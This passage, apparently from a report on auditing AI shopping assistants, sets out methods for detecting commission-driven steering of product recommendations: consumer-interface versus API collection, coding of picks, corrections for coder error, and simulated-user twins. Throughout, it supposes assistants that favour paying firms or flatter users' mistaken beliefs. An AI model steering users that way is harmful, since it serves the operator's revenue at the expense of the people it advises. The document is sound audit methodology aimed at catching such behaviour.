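| Observable attributes | The assistant chooses favoured options more often than others with the same recorded attributes | Whether unrecorded qualities explain the difference, and whether past favouring shaped the recorded ones |
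| Outcomes for users | Favoured options serve users worse than the alternatives would have | What would have happened with options that were never shown, unless someone tests them |
| Independent expert ratings | The assistant recommends options that testers found inferior more often when they belong to the favoured group | Whether the user cared about something the testers did not measure |
| Other assistants | This assistant names favoured options more often than a named competitor does | Whether the competitor is steered, and whether both had the same options to choose from |

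## Collecting answers from the product people use, and coding them

Whichever standard auditors choose, they need to count how often the assistant picked a favoured option. This requires many answers like the ones ordinary users get, and a consistent way to decide which product each answer recommends.

The best published model for collecting answers is the September 2026 audit in which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 shopping questions to OpenAI's and Google's systems. They asked each question three times under five conditions: on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, through the two matching APIs, and in Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 responses. Nearly all the missing responses were from Google Search, where the auditors could recover an AI Overview for only 134 of 351 searches.

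### Where the requests come from

An auditor can write the requests or take them from real users. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took theirs from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M, two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. A language model flagged 3,432 messages that seemed to ask for commercial advice. The auditors used 593 of them to practise labelling, then read the other 2,839 and confirmed that 2,528 did ask for it.

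The auditors kept only broad questions about physical products. They dropped any question that gave a price, a place, a date or a product name, or that set more than one condition on the product. They sent the remaining 117 questions, which had a median length of eight words, exactly as the users had typed them, including spelling mistakes.

These rules make the answers easier to compare, but they leave out hotels, flights and subscriptions, where commissions may matter a great deal. An audit of hotel commissions would need its own questions. The people who wrote the messages in the two collections are also more interested in technology than the general public, so we can use their messages to see how some users phrase a request but not to estimate how often people make one.

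Templates give the auditor more control, but their wording may affect the answers. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models short questions about 42 kinds of product. The models usually answered Nike when asked to "name" a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to "recommend" one. Across the product categories, a model gave its usual brand 89% of the time when asked to name one, but only 57% of the time when asked to recommend one. When the recommendation was followed by "Which one would you pick?", the model picked its usual brand 31% of the time. In 26 of the 42 categories, the most common pick across all the models differed from the brand they most often named.

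Those changes occurred without any payment, yet they are larger than many plausible effects of a commission. An auditor should therefore use identical wording in the conditions being compared, and repeat the test with several wordings to see whether the result holds. Real messages are a good source of those wordings.

### Consumer interface or API

An API is much easier to work with than a website. The auditor can choose the model, fix its settings and send thousands of requests from a short program, while a script that reads a website may stop working whenever the operator changes the page. But Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, point out that auditors who use an API must either trust that its data match what users see or find a way to check. Two teams that checked in 2026 both found differences between the API's data and what users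 see.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after capturing the website's answer. On average, the website and API answers had only 12.0% of their source domains (websites such as techradar.com) in common for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of the Gemini pairs, the two answers had no domains in common.

These figures need a baseline because the sources change even between identical runs. Two runs of the same question on the same website shared 26.0% of their domains for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. Switching to the API therefore roughly halved an already low overlap.

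Gemini's API also showed different kinds of sources than its website. The API was 44 percentage points more likely to show YouTube as a source and 29 points more likely to show Reddit, with which Google has a licensing deal. An auditor using the API to study whether such deals affect which sources Gemini shows would greatly overestimate how often consumers see Reddit.

The audit compared the website's sources with the API's, but didn't measure how often the two recommended different products. Different sources only make different recommendations more likely. The auditors also couldn't be sure that they had matched the models, because the ChatGPT website didn't tell logged-out visitors which model they were using. They asked the chatbot, but couldn't verify its reply.

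*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to identical test questions through the API and on the website. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated runs agreed slightly more often (96.9% against 94.8%). Which model scored higher could also depend on the interface. On one test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but scored slightly lower on the website.

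They then tried to make the API behave like the website. When they added publicly circulated copies of the operators' hidden instructions, the consistency of the answers came close to the website's, but the gap in accuracy remained. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference. The table, adapted from their list of possible causes, shows why an outsider can't simply rebuild the consumer product.

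| Part of the system | Consumer interface | API | Can an outsider match them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The operator's own | None unless the developer adds them | Only roughly, from leaked copies |
| Model version | The operator's choice, sometimes undisclosed | The developer picks a named model | No way to confirm it |
| User context | May include past chats and saved preferences | Only what the developer sends | Largely, by turning these features off |
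| Web search and other tools | May start automatically | Only if the developer enables them | Partly; Wang and colleagues could not turn off Gemini's search |
| Randomness and reasoning settings | The operator's defaults | The developer can change some of them | Partly, by trying different values |
| Display | Formatting and citations, possibly with filtering | Plain text or data | Yes for the text, but not for hidden filtering |

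The test questions had correct answers and weren't about shopping, so 3.4 points is not an estimate of how much product choices would differ. For an audit of steering, the table is more worrying than the average. An operator could build a commercial preference into the hidden instructions, or into a product search that only the consumer version uses. An audit through the API would then miss the steering on the website. It could also find a preference that website users don't encounter, if the consumer product corrects a lopsided preference in the underlying model.

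An API is still useful for trying out questions and for experiments that would take too long on a website. But any claim about what consumers get needs to be based on answers collected from the consumer interface.

### Running the sessions

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues opened a new browser profile for each chatbot request, did not log in, and rejected optional cookies, so one conversation could not carry over into the next. An auditor using this method can't see what the assistant tells a customer with an account and a history.

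An audit also needs to control location carefully, because products, prices and advertising differ between countries. The auditors sent their requests through home internet connections in the Netherlands and set the browser's region and time zone to match, so their results show what someone in the Netherlands would get when asking mostly in English.

The auditors went through the whole list three times, reshuffling it before each pass, which left a median of roughly two hours between repeats of a question. If they had asked all the laptop questions in the morning and all the phone questions at night, an update to the assistant at noon could have looked like a difference between laptops and phones. Similarly, in a test of steering, an auditor who collects every answer for one condition on Monday and every answer for the other on Tuesday can't separate the effect of the condition from the effect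 of the day. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by preparing the same question in every browser window and API session and submitting them all within seconds.

Three repeats are enough to show that answers vary, but measuring a small shift takes many more repeats, and websites are slow to query. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions in three hours to avoid burdening the operators or triggering their defences against bots. At that rate, the 351 requests that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues made to each website would take about seven hours.

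The subscription plan also affects what an auditor can see. According to Qiu and Mei, ChatGPT may show advertisements to users of the free version and of Go, a low-cost plan. An auditor with a more expensive account could collect thousands of answers without seeing an advertisement.

### What to save

The auditor should save the page, a screenshot and the network traffic, along with the time, location, plan and any model name shown. Advertisements should go in a separate field so that nobody mistakes an advertised product for the assistant's recommendation. If the assistant asks questions before recommending anything, the record should include the whole exchange.

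Sources are harder to record because operators reveal different parts of the process. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, web searches through ChatGPT's API returned an average of 37 pages per question, and the answers cited about three. The citations alone would have been a poor guide to which products the system could have found. Gemini's API returned the sources behind the answer but no separate list of search results, so the two systems' source lists aren't equivalent.

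An assistant may also answer without searching. In a spot check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for questions about all 42 product categories and never used it. The auditor should record whether the assistant searched, and should distinguish an answer that had no sources from one whose sources the auditor failed to capture.

A steering audit should keep the original web addresses, because the tracking codes at the end can include the affiliate identifier that shows who earns the commission. Auditors usually remove these codes before comparing addresses, which is sensible for counting websites.

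### How much the answers varied

The three consumer interfaces gave 836 responses, of which 700 recommended at least one product or brand. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted how often those 700 stated a preference in the first person, with phrases such as "my pick would be". ChatGPT did so in 79% of its responses, Gemini in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also called a product "the best" in 73% of its responses, Gemini in 43% and AI Overviews in 48%.

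A first-person preference isn't always a single choice. ChatGPT arranged its suggestions by category in 71% of responses, so an answer might contain one pick for students and another for people on a budget. Gemini's answers often contain no stated preference for an auditor to record. Asking "which one would you pick?" would produce one, but Parikh's results suggest that the extra question can change the choice.

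To measure how much the products changed between repeats, the auditors used the Jaccard overlap. It divides the number of products that two answers have in common by the number of different products in the two answers together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one answer recommends headphones from Sony, Bose and Sennheiser, and another recommends the same Sony and Bose models plus a pair from Apple. The answers share two of the four products named, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

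The average overlap between repeats of the same question was 0.178 for ChatGPT, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews. If every answer had recommended five products, those figures would correspond to about 1.5, 2.2 and 3 shared products. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview did.

The true overlaps are probably higher, because the auditors did not merge different names for the same product. If the second headphone answer has "QC Ultra" instead of "QuietComfort Ultra" for the Bose model, a program that compares names finds one shared product out of five, and the overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.2. An assistant that varies its product names more will look less consistent than others even if its advice is just as stable.

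The Jaccard overlap also ignores which product the assistant preferred. Two answers that list the same three headphones score 1 even if the assistant picks Sony in one and Bose in the other. For single-option answers, a better measure of consistency is how often the assistant picks the same product in two answers to the same question.

The audit shows how much answers vary and how forcefully different assistants word them, which an auditor has to know before looking for a shift due to money. None of its figures measures steering, because it did not define a favoured group or vary an incentive. An assistant that switched among ten phones, all from a firm that pays the operator, would have very low overlap but could still be heavily steered.

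### Turning an answer into a recorded choice

Coding is the step before counting, in which a person or a language model reads each answer and records what it recommends. Many answers can be read in more than one way, so the coding rules, or codebook, should be written before the main collection starts.

The most important entry is the pick. Parikh recorded the one brand each reply recommended, or no pick if the reply was a list, a question or a refusal, which happened 17% of the time. Recording the first product in the answer is quicker but unreliable. In Parikh's two-question test, a model's usual brand came first in 60% of the lists that included it, but the model then picked it in only 37%.

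Answers without a pick should stay in the data. Suppose that in 100 conversations the assistant picks a favoured product 20 times, picks another product 63 times and makes no pick 17 times. The favoured share is 20% of all conversations but 24% of the picks. If the incentive leads the assistant to make no pick in some conversations where it would have recommended a rival, the second figure can rise even though the assistant recommends favoured products no more often. Reporting both figures lets readers see when this happens.

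Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' codebook separates three reasons for not recommending a product: safety, a lack of knowledge, and the need to know more about the user. Coders also record how a recommendation is worded, noting whether the answer calls a product the best, states a preference in the first person, gives a price, describes reviews or adds a caution such as "that depends". These entries can reveal a change in emphasis when the pick stays the same. A product does not count as recommended if the answer tells the user to avoid it.

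When an answer has several picks, the coder should record each one and its category. The auditor can then apply a rule chosen in advance, such as counting only the overall winner or splitting one vote equally among the category winners.

Coders also need a rule for recording product names. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues told coders to record "Macbook air M3 or M4" as two products, while Parikh merged spellings and product names into one brand. Coders need to record the brand if a manufacturer pays for promotion, and the shop if a shop pays commission. Without the shop, an audit could miss an assistant that recommends the same headphones every time but sends buyers to whichever shop pays it most.

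After recording the picks, the auditor can count how often each model chose its maker's own products. In Parikh's test, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. These answers came from developer services, so they don't show what Google's consumer products recommend.

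### ChoiceEval's method for comparing free-text answers

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) developed a larger-scale coding method, ChoiceEval, in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write questions for nine kinds of consumer, such as people on a budget or those who value convenience. This gave 207 questions on each of ten topics, including laptops, hotel chains and universities. In March 2025 they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all 2,070 questions, starting a new chat for each question.

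The researchers then used GPT-4o to extract up to five recommendations from every answer, repeating this five times per answer. They kept the five names that came up most often across the runs, and a person merged variants such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". This turned every answer into a short list that the researchers could compare with the others.

Averaged over the ten topics, the option each model named most often appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers. Tesla was in the top five in about 90% of each model's answers about electric cars, and Samsung was in the top five in at least 91% of the answers about smartphones.

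Most of the lists also leaned towards the United States. In GPT-4o's answers about running shoes, American brands appeared about 4.4 times as often as European ones, although four of the ten best-selling brands worldwide were American and three were European. But in DeepSeek's answers about weekend trips, European cities appeared about 2.7 times as often as American ones.

All three models are now old, and a lean towards American brands isn't steering anyway. Rienecker and colleagues think the main cause is probably the large amount of American, English-language text in the training data. They did not test whether the operators earned more from those brands.

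Rienecker and colleagues also reported that preferences were very stable. When they repeated the laptop questions five times, the rankings of the most recommended brands had correlations above 0.95. This is compatible with the low overlaps in the September 2026 audit because the two studies measured different things. Rienecker and colleagues added up brands over 207 questions, while Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared individual products in pairs of answers. Totals can stay nearly the same even when single answers change a great deal, just as the share of sixes in a thousand die rolls is predictable even though each roll isn't. A steering audit relies on totals, so it is still possible when single answers are unstable.

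ChoiceEval is less suitable for single-option answers because it records the set of five brands in an answer but not which one the answer recommends. An answer that strongly recommends Tesla and briefly mentions four other brands produces the same set as one that presents all five as equals. An auditor could keep the repeated readings but ask the coder to record the recommended option as well as the list.

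Repeated readings remove random slips, but if GPT-4o consistently misreads a certain kind of answer, it will probably do so in all five. A human reviewer checked 15 questions per topic and agreed with every list after names were merged. That is reassuring for this fairly simple task, but deciding which of several products an answer really favours is harder.

### Checking a language model's coding

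To test how well a language model codes answers, people label a sample themselves and compare their labels with the model's. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues first practised on some answers and refined their codebook. Three people then labelled 90 new answers independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, without seeing the model's labels.

Keeping those labels hidden is a useful precaution. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistance to 71 people looking for failures in shopping chatbots, and the participants often accepted the AI's assessments with little change. People who see the model's label first may agree with it more than they otherwise would, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

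The table shows how well the model's labels matched the human ones, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What the coder had to decide | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Which products the answer recommends | 0.882 |
| Whether it states a preference in the first person | 0.776 |
| Whether it calls a product the best | 0.698 |
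| Whether it asks the user a question | 0.641 |
| Whether it recommends a product or brand at all | 0.632 |
| Whether it has one main recommendation plus alternatives | 0.439 |
| Whether it is an unranked list | 0.079 |

The model was good at listing products but much worse at deciding whether one of them was the main recommendation, which is the distinction an audit of single-option answers depends on most. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not use the last two labels in their results, and these agreement figures come from only 56 responses, so a clearer rule might improve agreement. Parikh's simpler rule for committed picks matched a human reader on 87% to 97% of replies in three samples. Those percentages include agreement by chance, so they can't be compared directly with alpha.

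The choice of coder can affect the conclusion even when every option looks reasonable. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and various instructions. Even the best model led to the wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. By picking a convenient model and rewording its instructions a few times, a researcher could have found a "significant" effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

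Newer models are probably better at coding answers, but an auditor could still try several and choose the one that gives the result they want. The auditor should therefore fix the model and its instructions before looking at the favoured shares, and report any other versions tried.

### How coding errors change the result

Two numbers describe a coder's accuracy. Sensitivity is the proportion of favoured picks that the coder correctly records as favoured. Specificity is the proportion of all other answers that the coder correctly records as not favoured. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true share and the share that the coder reports:

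observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity).

Suppose an assistant picks favoured headphones in 20% of conversations without an incentive and 25% with one. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the coder reports

0.90 × 20% + 5% = 23% and 0.90 × 25% + 5% = 27.5%.

Both shares are too high, but the last term is the same in each, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one share from the other. The observed difference is the true difference times (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so a 5-point shift appears as 4.5 points. With both rates at 0.80, it would appear as 3 points. Errors of this kind make steering look smaller and harder to detect, but they don't make it appear where there is none.

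That reassurance holds only if the coder is equally accurate in both conditions. Suppose the incentive does not change the picks at all, but makes the assistant praise the favoured headphones more warmly even when it recommends another pair. The coder now mistakes more of those answers for favoured picks, and specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The true share is 20% in both conditions, but the coder reports 23% without the incentive and

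0.85 × 20% + 10% = 27%

with it. The 4-point shift in picks comes entirely from the coder.

Errors can also reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on exam questions, using a third model to mark the answers. On the biology questions, the marker was much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. A correction that assumed the marker's error rates were the same for both models put the weaker one ahead and made that result look reliable.

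An auditor who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

To estimate those rates, people have to label some answers by hand. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed share of 30%, it took about 200 human-labelled answers to get the uncertainty interval under 10 points wide, even with an unlimited number of machine-coded answers. Ten points is still twice the shift in the headphone example.

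Fiedler advises estimating the error rates separately for each group being compared. In a steering audit, this means the auditor draws the human-labelled sample from answers with and without the incentive, and doesn't tell the human coders which are which. If the machine coder's accuracy differs between the two sets, the auditor should correct each set's share using that set's error rates, or have people code all the answers.

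## Simulated users: testing whether the choice depends on who asks

Once auditors can collect and code answers, they can test what changes the assistant's picks. The user is the easiest thing to vary. An outsider can't set commissions, but anyone can open an account and tell the assistant that they are a student, a first-time buyer or a frequent flyer. An account or profile that an auditor builds for this purpose is called a simulated user.

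The auditor compares

P(F | r, u₁, C, i) with P(F | r, u₂, C, i),

the probabilities that the assistant picks a favoured option for two users who make the same request. The difference between them isn't S, because the incentive stays the same throughout. It points to steering only if the trait that separates the users shouldn't affect the choice. A student and a banker may well need different laptops. But if two people have the same budget and requirements, and one admits to knowing nothing about laptops, they should get much the same advice. If the novice gets a paying firm's laptop far more often, the firm may be getting extra help with the customers least likely to object. (The auditor should first check that the firm's laptop isn't simply easier to use.)

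An assistant that favours paying firms to the same degree for every user passes this test, because both probabilities rise together. To detect this bias, the auditor needs users for whom the right choice is already known.

### Control twins

Suppose a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old simulated user ask for a phone and get different answers. Age may be the reason, but the assistant might also have given two 25-year-olds different answers. The auditor therefore needs a third simulated user, identical to one of the first two. Any difference between the answers the identical users get is background noise, and the auditor checks whether the answers for the two ages differ by more than that.

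The standard version of this method comes from *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, a 2013 study of Google by Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues. To test whether gender affected search results, they opened four new accounts: one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account as the control. They ran the same 120 searches from each account every day for a week. Most of the searches came from Google's list of the previous year's popular queries, and the topics included gadgets, clothing brands, travel, politics and health.

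The researchers removed other sources of variation one at a time. All the accounts sent a given search at the same moment, from neighbouring internet addresses, to a single Google address. The researchers also left 11 minutes between searches, because one search could affect the next, and this effect disappeared after ten minutes. Someone who had just looked up "hawaii" and then searched for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters got results about shops in Hawaii. In one test, only about seven of the ten results matched those of a browser that had skipped the first search.

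Location changed about one result in ten. Being logged in changed the order of the results. Gender, age, browser and operating system had no measurable effect.

During the study, nine of the 22 machines that the researchers had rented in one Virginia data centre received British results, probably because a database had placed their addresses in the wrong country. If the "male" account had run on one of those nine and the "female" account on one of the other 13, Google would have seemed to send men to British websites.

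Operators will probably attribute such differences to ordinary variation. When the rival search engine DuckDuckGo published a study of Google's personalisation, Google's Danny Sullivan replied that personalisation was very limited and that results differed because of location, language, platform and sometimes time, Search Engine Land reported. An auditor with a control twin can measure how much of the difference these factors explain.

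### Building twins for an assistant

Search results in 2012 were stable enough that Hannak and colleagues could take how often results differed between two different accounts and subtract how often they differed between two identical accounts. Assistants' picks vary so much that this calculation can fail.

Suppose an assistant recommends hotel X to user A in 60% of conversations and hotel Y in the rest. It does the same for A's twin, so their picks disagree in

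2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

of paired requests. User B, who differs in one trait, gets X in 70% of conversations. The picks for A and B disagree in

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%

of requests. The trait has moved ten points of the recommendations to X, but A and B disagree less often than the twins do. The auditor should compare X's share for each user instead. The twins still show how far shares drift by chance. If X gets 60% with A and 52% with A's twin, a ten-point gap between A and B is not convincing.

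Giving a simulated user a trait is more complicated with an assistant than filling in an age on a Google profile. The simplest way is to state the trait in the request. Both simulated users in a pair should then say something about themselves, such as "I'm new to running" and "I've been running for years", so that their messages differ in content but not in length or friendliness.

Even one changed phrase can carry several meanings. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter on such audits, discusses this problem in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, where résumés with White-sounding names such as Emily got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha. Critics asked whether employers were reacting to race, to unfamiliar names or to the social class the names suggested. Similarly, a shopper who writes "money is no object" reveals wealth but also invites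 expensive suggestions. Auditors can try several phrases that share only the intended meaning and see whether the result holds.

Many assistants can also save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. To test whether this changes the recommendation, the auditor puts the trait into one twin's memory and a neutral fact into the other's. The auditor should then check what each account has actually stored, since the assistant may have saved something else as well, before opening a new conversation in each account with an identical request.

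Long histories are harder to match. Two Google accounts that made the same searches at the same times had the same search history, but two assistant accounts that send the same messages soon have different histories, because the assistant's replies differ and become part of the record. The assistant may have praised Bose headphones to one account a month ago and Sony headphones to the other, and waiting 11 minutes won't erase that difference. The auditor needs many pairs of accounts and should treat each account as one case, however many questions it asks. Otherwise, one chance remark in an early conversation could affect a hundred later answers and be mistaken for a hundred pieces of evidence.

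Finally, because assistants ask questions, the auditor should write an answer sheet for each simulated user in advance, with the budget, the intended use and every preference, plus a stock reply such as "I don't mind" for anything unexpected. The twins' sheets should differ only in the trait under test. If the assistant asks one twin about comfort and the other about price, the auditor should allow this, because the assistant may be steering users through its choice of questions.

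### Trained testers and human advisers

Auditors of human salespeople had to script conversations long before chatbots existed. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a 1995 study in which Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 American dealerships. The testers in each pair differed in race or gender and bargained for the same model at the same dealership, usually within a few days of each other. All the testers were 28 to 32 years old, with similar education, clothes and rented cars, and they memorised answers to a long list of questions the dealer might ask. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did.

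Financial advisers resemble AI assistants more closely than car dealers do, because they recommend a product and may earn more from some products than from others. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained testers on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. The testers posed as ordinary savers seeking investment help, and the researchers varied the portfolio each one claimed to have. Some said they had chased recent high returns, some said they held a lot of their employer's shares, and some said they had a well-diversified portfolio of low-fee index funds, which follow the market. A comparison group said they held cash.

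Good advice would have discouraged the first two groups and mostly left the index funds alone. The advisers encouraged return-chasing, which served their interests, and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even on testers who already had the index funds. They recommended active funds in about half of the visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten. Some advisers may sincerely believe that active funds do better, so the visits can't prove bad faith. But honest mistakes should sometimes have cost the advisers money, and these mostly benefited them.

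*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) used two kinds of life insurance in India. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance adds a savings plan, costs much more and pays the agent a higher commission. Customers could get the same cover and more savings by buying term insurance and putting the difference in price in a safe savings account, so whole life was the worse buy for nearly everyone.

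The testers' scripts varied what the customer needed and what the customer believed. Some testers said they worried about their families if they died early and wanted to cover that risk cheaply, which pointed to term insurance. Others said they also wanted to save but lacked the discipline to do it alone, which was the strongest reason to recommend whole life. Separately, testers said they had heard that one of the two products was good. Agents recommended whole life in most visits, even when the tester's stated need pointed to term. They also tended to go along with what the tester had heard, even when it was wrong.

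The researchers also found that after a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one type of policy, agents recommended that type less often and switched to other high-commission products that the rule didn't cover.

Varying need and belief separately is also a good way to test assistants, because they often agree with users. An auditor could give two simulated shoppers identical needs but have one say "I've heard Sony is the best" and the other say the same of Bose. An assistant that flatters its users will defer to both. If Bose pays the operator and Sony doesn't, an assistant that steers users toward Bose would accept the mistaken belief that helps Bose and correct the one that helps Sony. The auditor should then repeat the test with other brands, because one of the two beliefs might be closer to the truth.

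### Voting advice with a known right answer

In the Boston and Indian studies, researchers could judge the advice because they had invented customers for whom one product was clearly better. The Dutch data protection authority used the same approach on a much larger scale before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, when it tested voting advice from the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat.

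The Netherlands has two established online voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask about 30 questions and show which parties' positions are closest to the voter's. The authority created fictitious voters whose views matched the parties' positions, gave those views to the chatbots and asked for the best matches. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, Euronews, 2025) reports 200 profiles for each party in parliament. *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (Al Jazeera, 2025) gives a total of 1,500 and reports that the chatbots had to name three parties for each voter; the headline results concern the first choice.

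*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that the first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. The PVV got about 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs exactly.

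Those percentages are easy to interpret because each party had the same number of profiles. Parliament had 15 parties at the time, so a chatbot that matched every voter correctly would have named each party in about 7% of cases and the two leading parties together in about 13%. If the authority had instead collected advice given to real voters, the 56% might have reflected the popularity of two parties that were forecast to win the most seats.

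An auditor who knows the right answer doesn't need to guess what an unsteered assistant would have chosen, and can detect a tilt even if it affects all users equally. Most comparisons between users are weaker because they lack this baseline.

The auditor can also see which way the mistakes go. Suppose two of ten headphone makers pay an assistant's operator, and the auditor writes 100 shopper profiles for each maker, so that only its pair meets all the requirements. An assistant that errs 20% of the time, spreading its errors evenly over the nine wrong pairs, would send shoppers who should get a non-paying maker's pair to a paying maker in

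20% × 2/9 = 4.4%

of cases. If the true figure is 15%, the errors favour the paying makers, or at least something about them. Shoppers who should get a paying maker's pair provide a second check, since the assistant should miss those pairs about as often as any others.

The Dutch result was lopsided, but nobody suggested that the parties had paid for it. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Euronews that language models are "basically statistical machines" and may settle on a party that seems a safe choice for the user's end of the political spectrum. That doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots also named JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. An audit of product recommendations could also find a tilt that payment didn't cause, so it would still need evidence that the tilt is linked to payment.

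The right answer also depends on how StemWijzer and Kieskompas define it, which is by comparing positions on a limited set of statements. A chatbot that also considered how a party had behaved in government could disagree with them without being wrong. This matters most for voters who fall between two similar parties and least for voters who match one party exactly, so the near-absence of the CDA and BBB from the recommendations is stronger evidence than the 56% figure.

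Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026), writing in *Researchers*, built fictitious Danish voters from the answers of actual candidates, so the right party for each voter was known. They again found that chatbots favoured certain parties. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), by contrast, the prompt gave Gemini a table of survey respondents with their views on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and told it to name one party for each. Several German parties could suit the same three answers, so a respondent may have no single right answer. Putting many people in one table also allows one person's answers to affect the advice to the next, so an auditor who wants independent picks should start a new conversation for each user.

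In March 2026 the Dutch authority warned that chatbots were ignoring local parties before the municipal elections, NL Times reported. A small manufacturer's product may likewise be the right answer for a profile but never come up because the assistant can't find it, so the auditor should check that the assistant knows of every option used to build the profiles.

### Simulated histories and real ones

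The main objection to simulated users is that they don't resemble real ones. A real customer may have two years of conversations about work, health and family, while a test account has a few scripted chats. An operator may also be able to recognise the account as a test.

Hannak and colleagues also tested real people, and their results offer some support for this objection. They paid 200 Americans $2 each to run 80 searches from their own Google accounts. Each time, two new accounts ran the same search at the same moment. Results differed between a real user and a new account 11.7 percentage points more often than between the two new accounts.

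The researchers then tried to produce such differences artificially. They had 20 accounts imitate particular groups, such as people with high incomes, by making 100 typical searches a day. In further experiments, the accounts also clicked on results or visited websites popular with their group. None of these histories measurably changed the results.

Much of the gap came from location. All the requests went through the same internet address, but real users still got shops near their homes, presumably because Google knew where they lived. The auditors had given their simulated users ages, incomes and levels of education but no home towns. Simulated histories can miss whatever the auditor didn't think to include, so finding no effect with them is weak evidence that there is none for real customers. A difference between well-matched twins still shows that the system reacts to the trait that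 differs between them.

Auditors who want real histories can ask people to donate past conversations or join a panel whose browsers record new ones. Xing et al. (2014) built an early tool of this kind, Bobble, a browser extension that showed people how their Google results differed from those others would get. In 2026, researchers used a panel to study brand mentions in assistants' answers.

Real records contain requests that an auditor might never invent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and sent it to Claude. But each real conversation happens only once, so nobody knows what the assistant would have recommended to the same person with a different history or without a commission. If people who donate their records and ask about luxury hotels are more often sent to a chain that pays a commission,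 their tastes may explain it.

| Method | Realism | Control | Privacy | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Scripted requests and short histories | The auditor sets each trait and can repeat the test | No real person's data | No volunteers, but the auditor decides which kinds of user to build |
| Donated conversations | Real requests and answers, often over months | None, since the conversations are over | Donors reveal past chats, which may mention other people | Donors volunteer and can hold back embarrassing chats |
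| Browser panel | Real use as it happens, sometimes including later purchases | None over what people ask | Continuous recording of what people do | Only people willing to accept the recording |
| Panel members who send the auditor's requests | Real histories but scripted requests | The auditor sets the wording and timing but not the history | Answers may repeat facts from the member's past chats | The same as for other panels |

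Self-selection is hard to correct afterwards. Hannak and colleagues' volunteers came from 43 states but were younger than the population, and all of them had Google accounts. An auditor can give older volunteers more weight in the results, but can't do the same for people who discuss their debts with the assistant and so refuse to share their chats.

The last method in the table most closely resembles Hannak and colleagues' study with 200 volunteers. For an assistant, a panel member's account and two new accounts would make the same hotel request at the same time. If the paying chain gets 30% of the picks among panel members and 20% among new accounts, real histories have raised its share by ten points. Some of that rise may be good personalisation, so the auditor would still need to check whether the chain suited those members.

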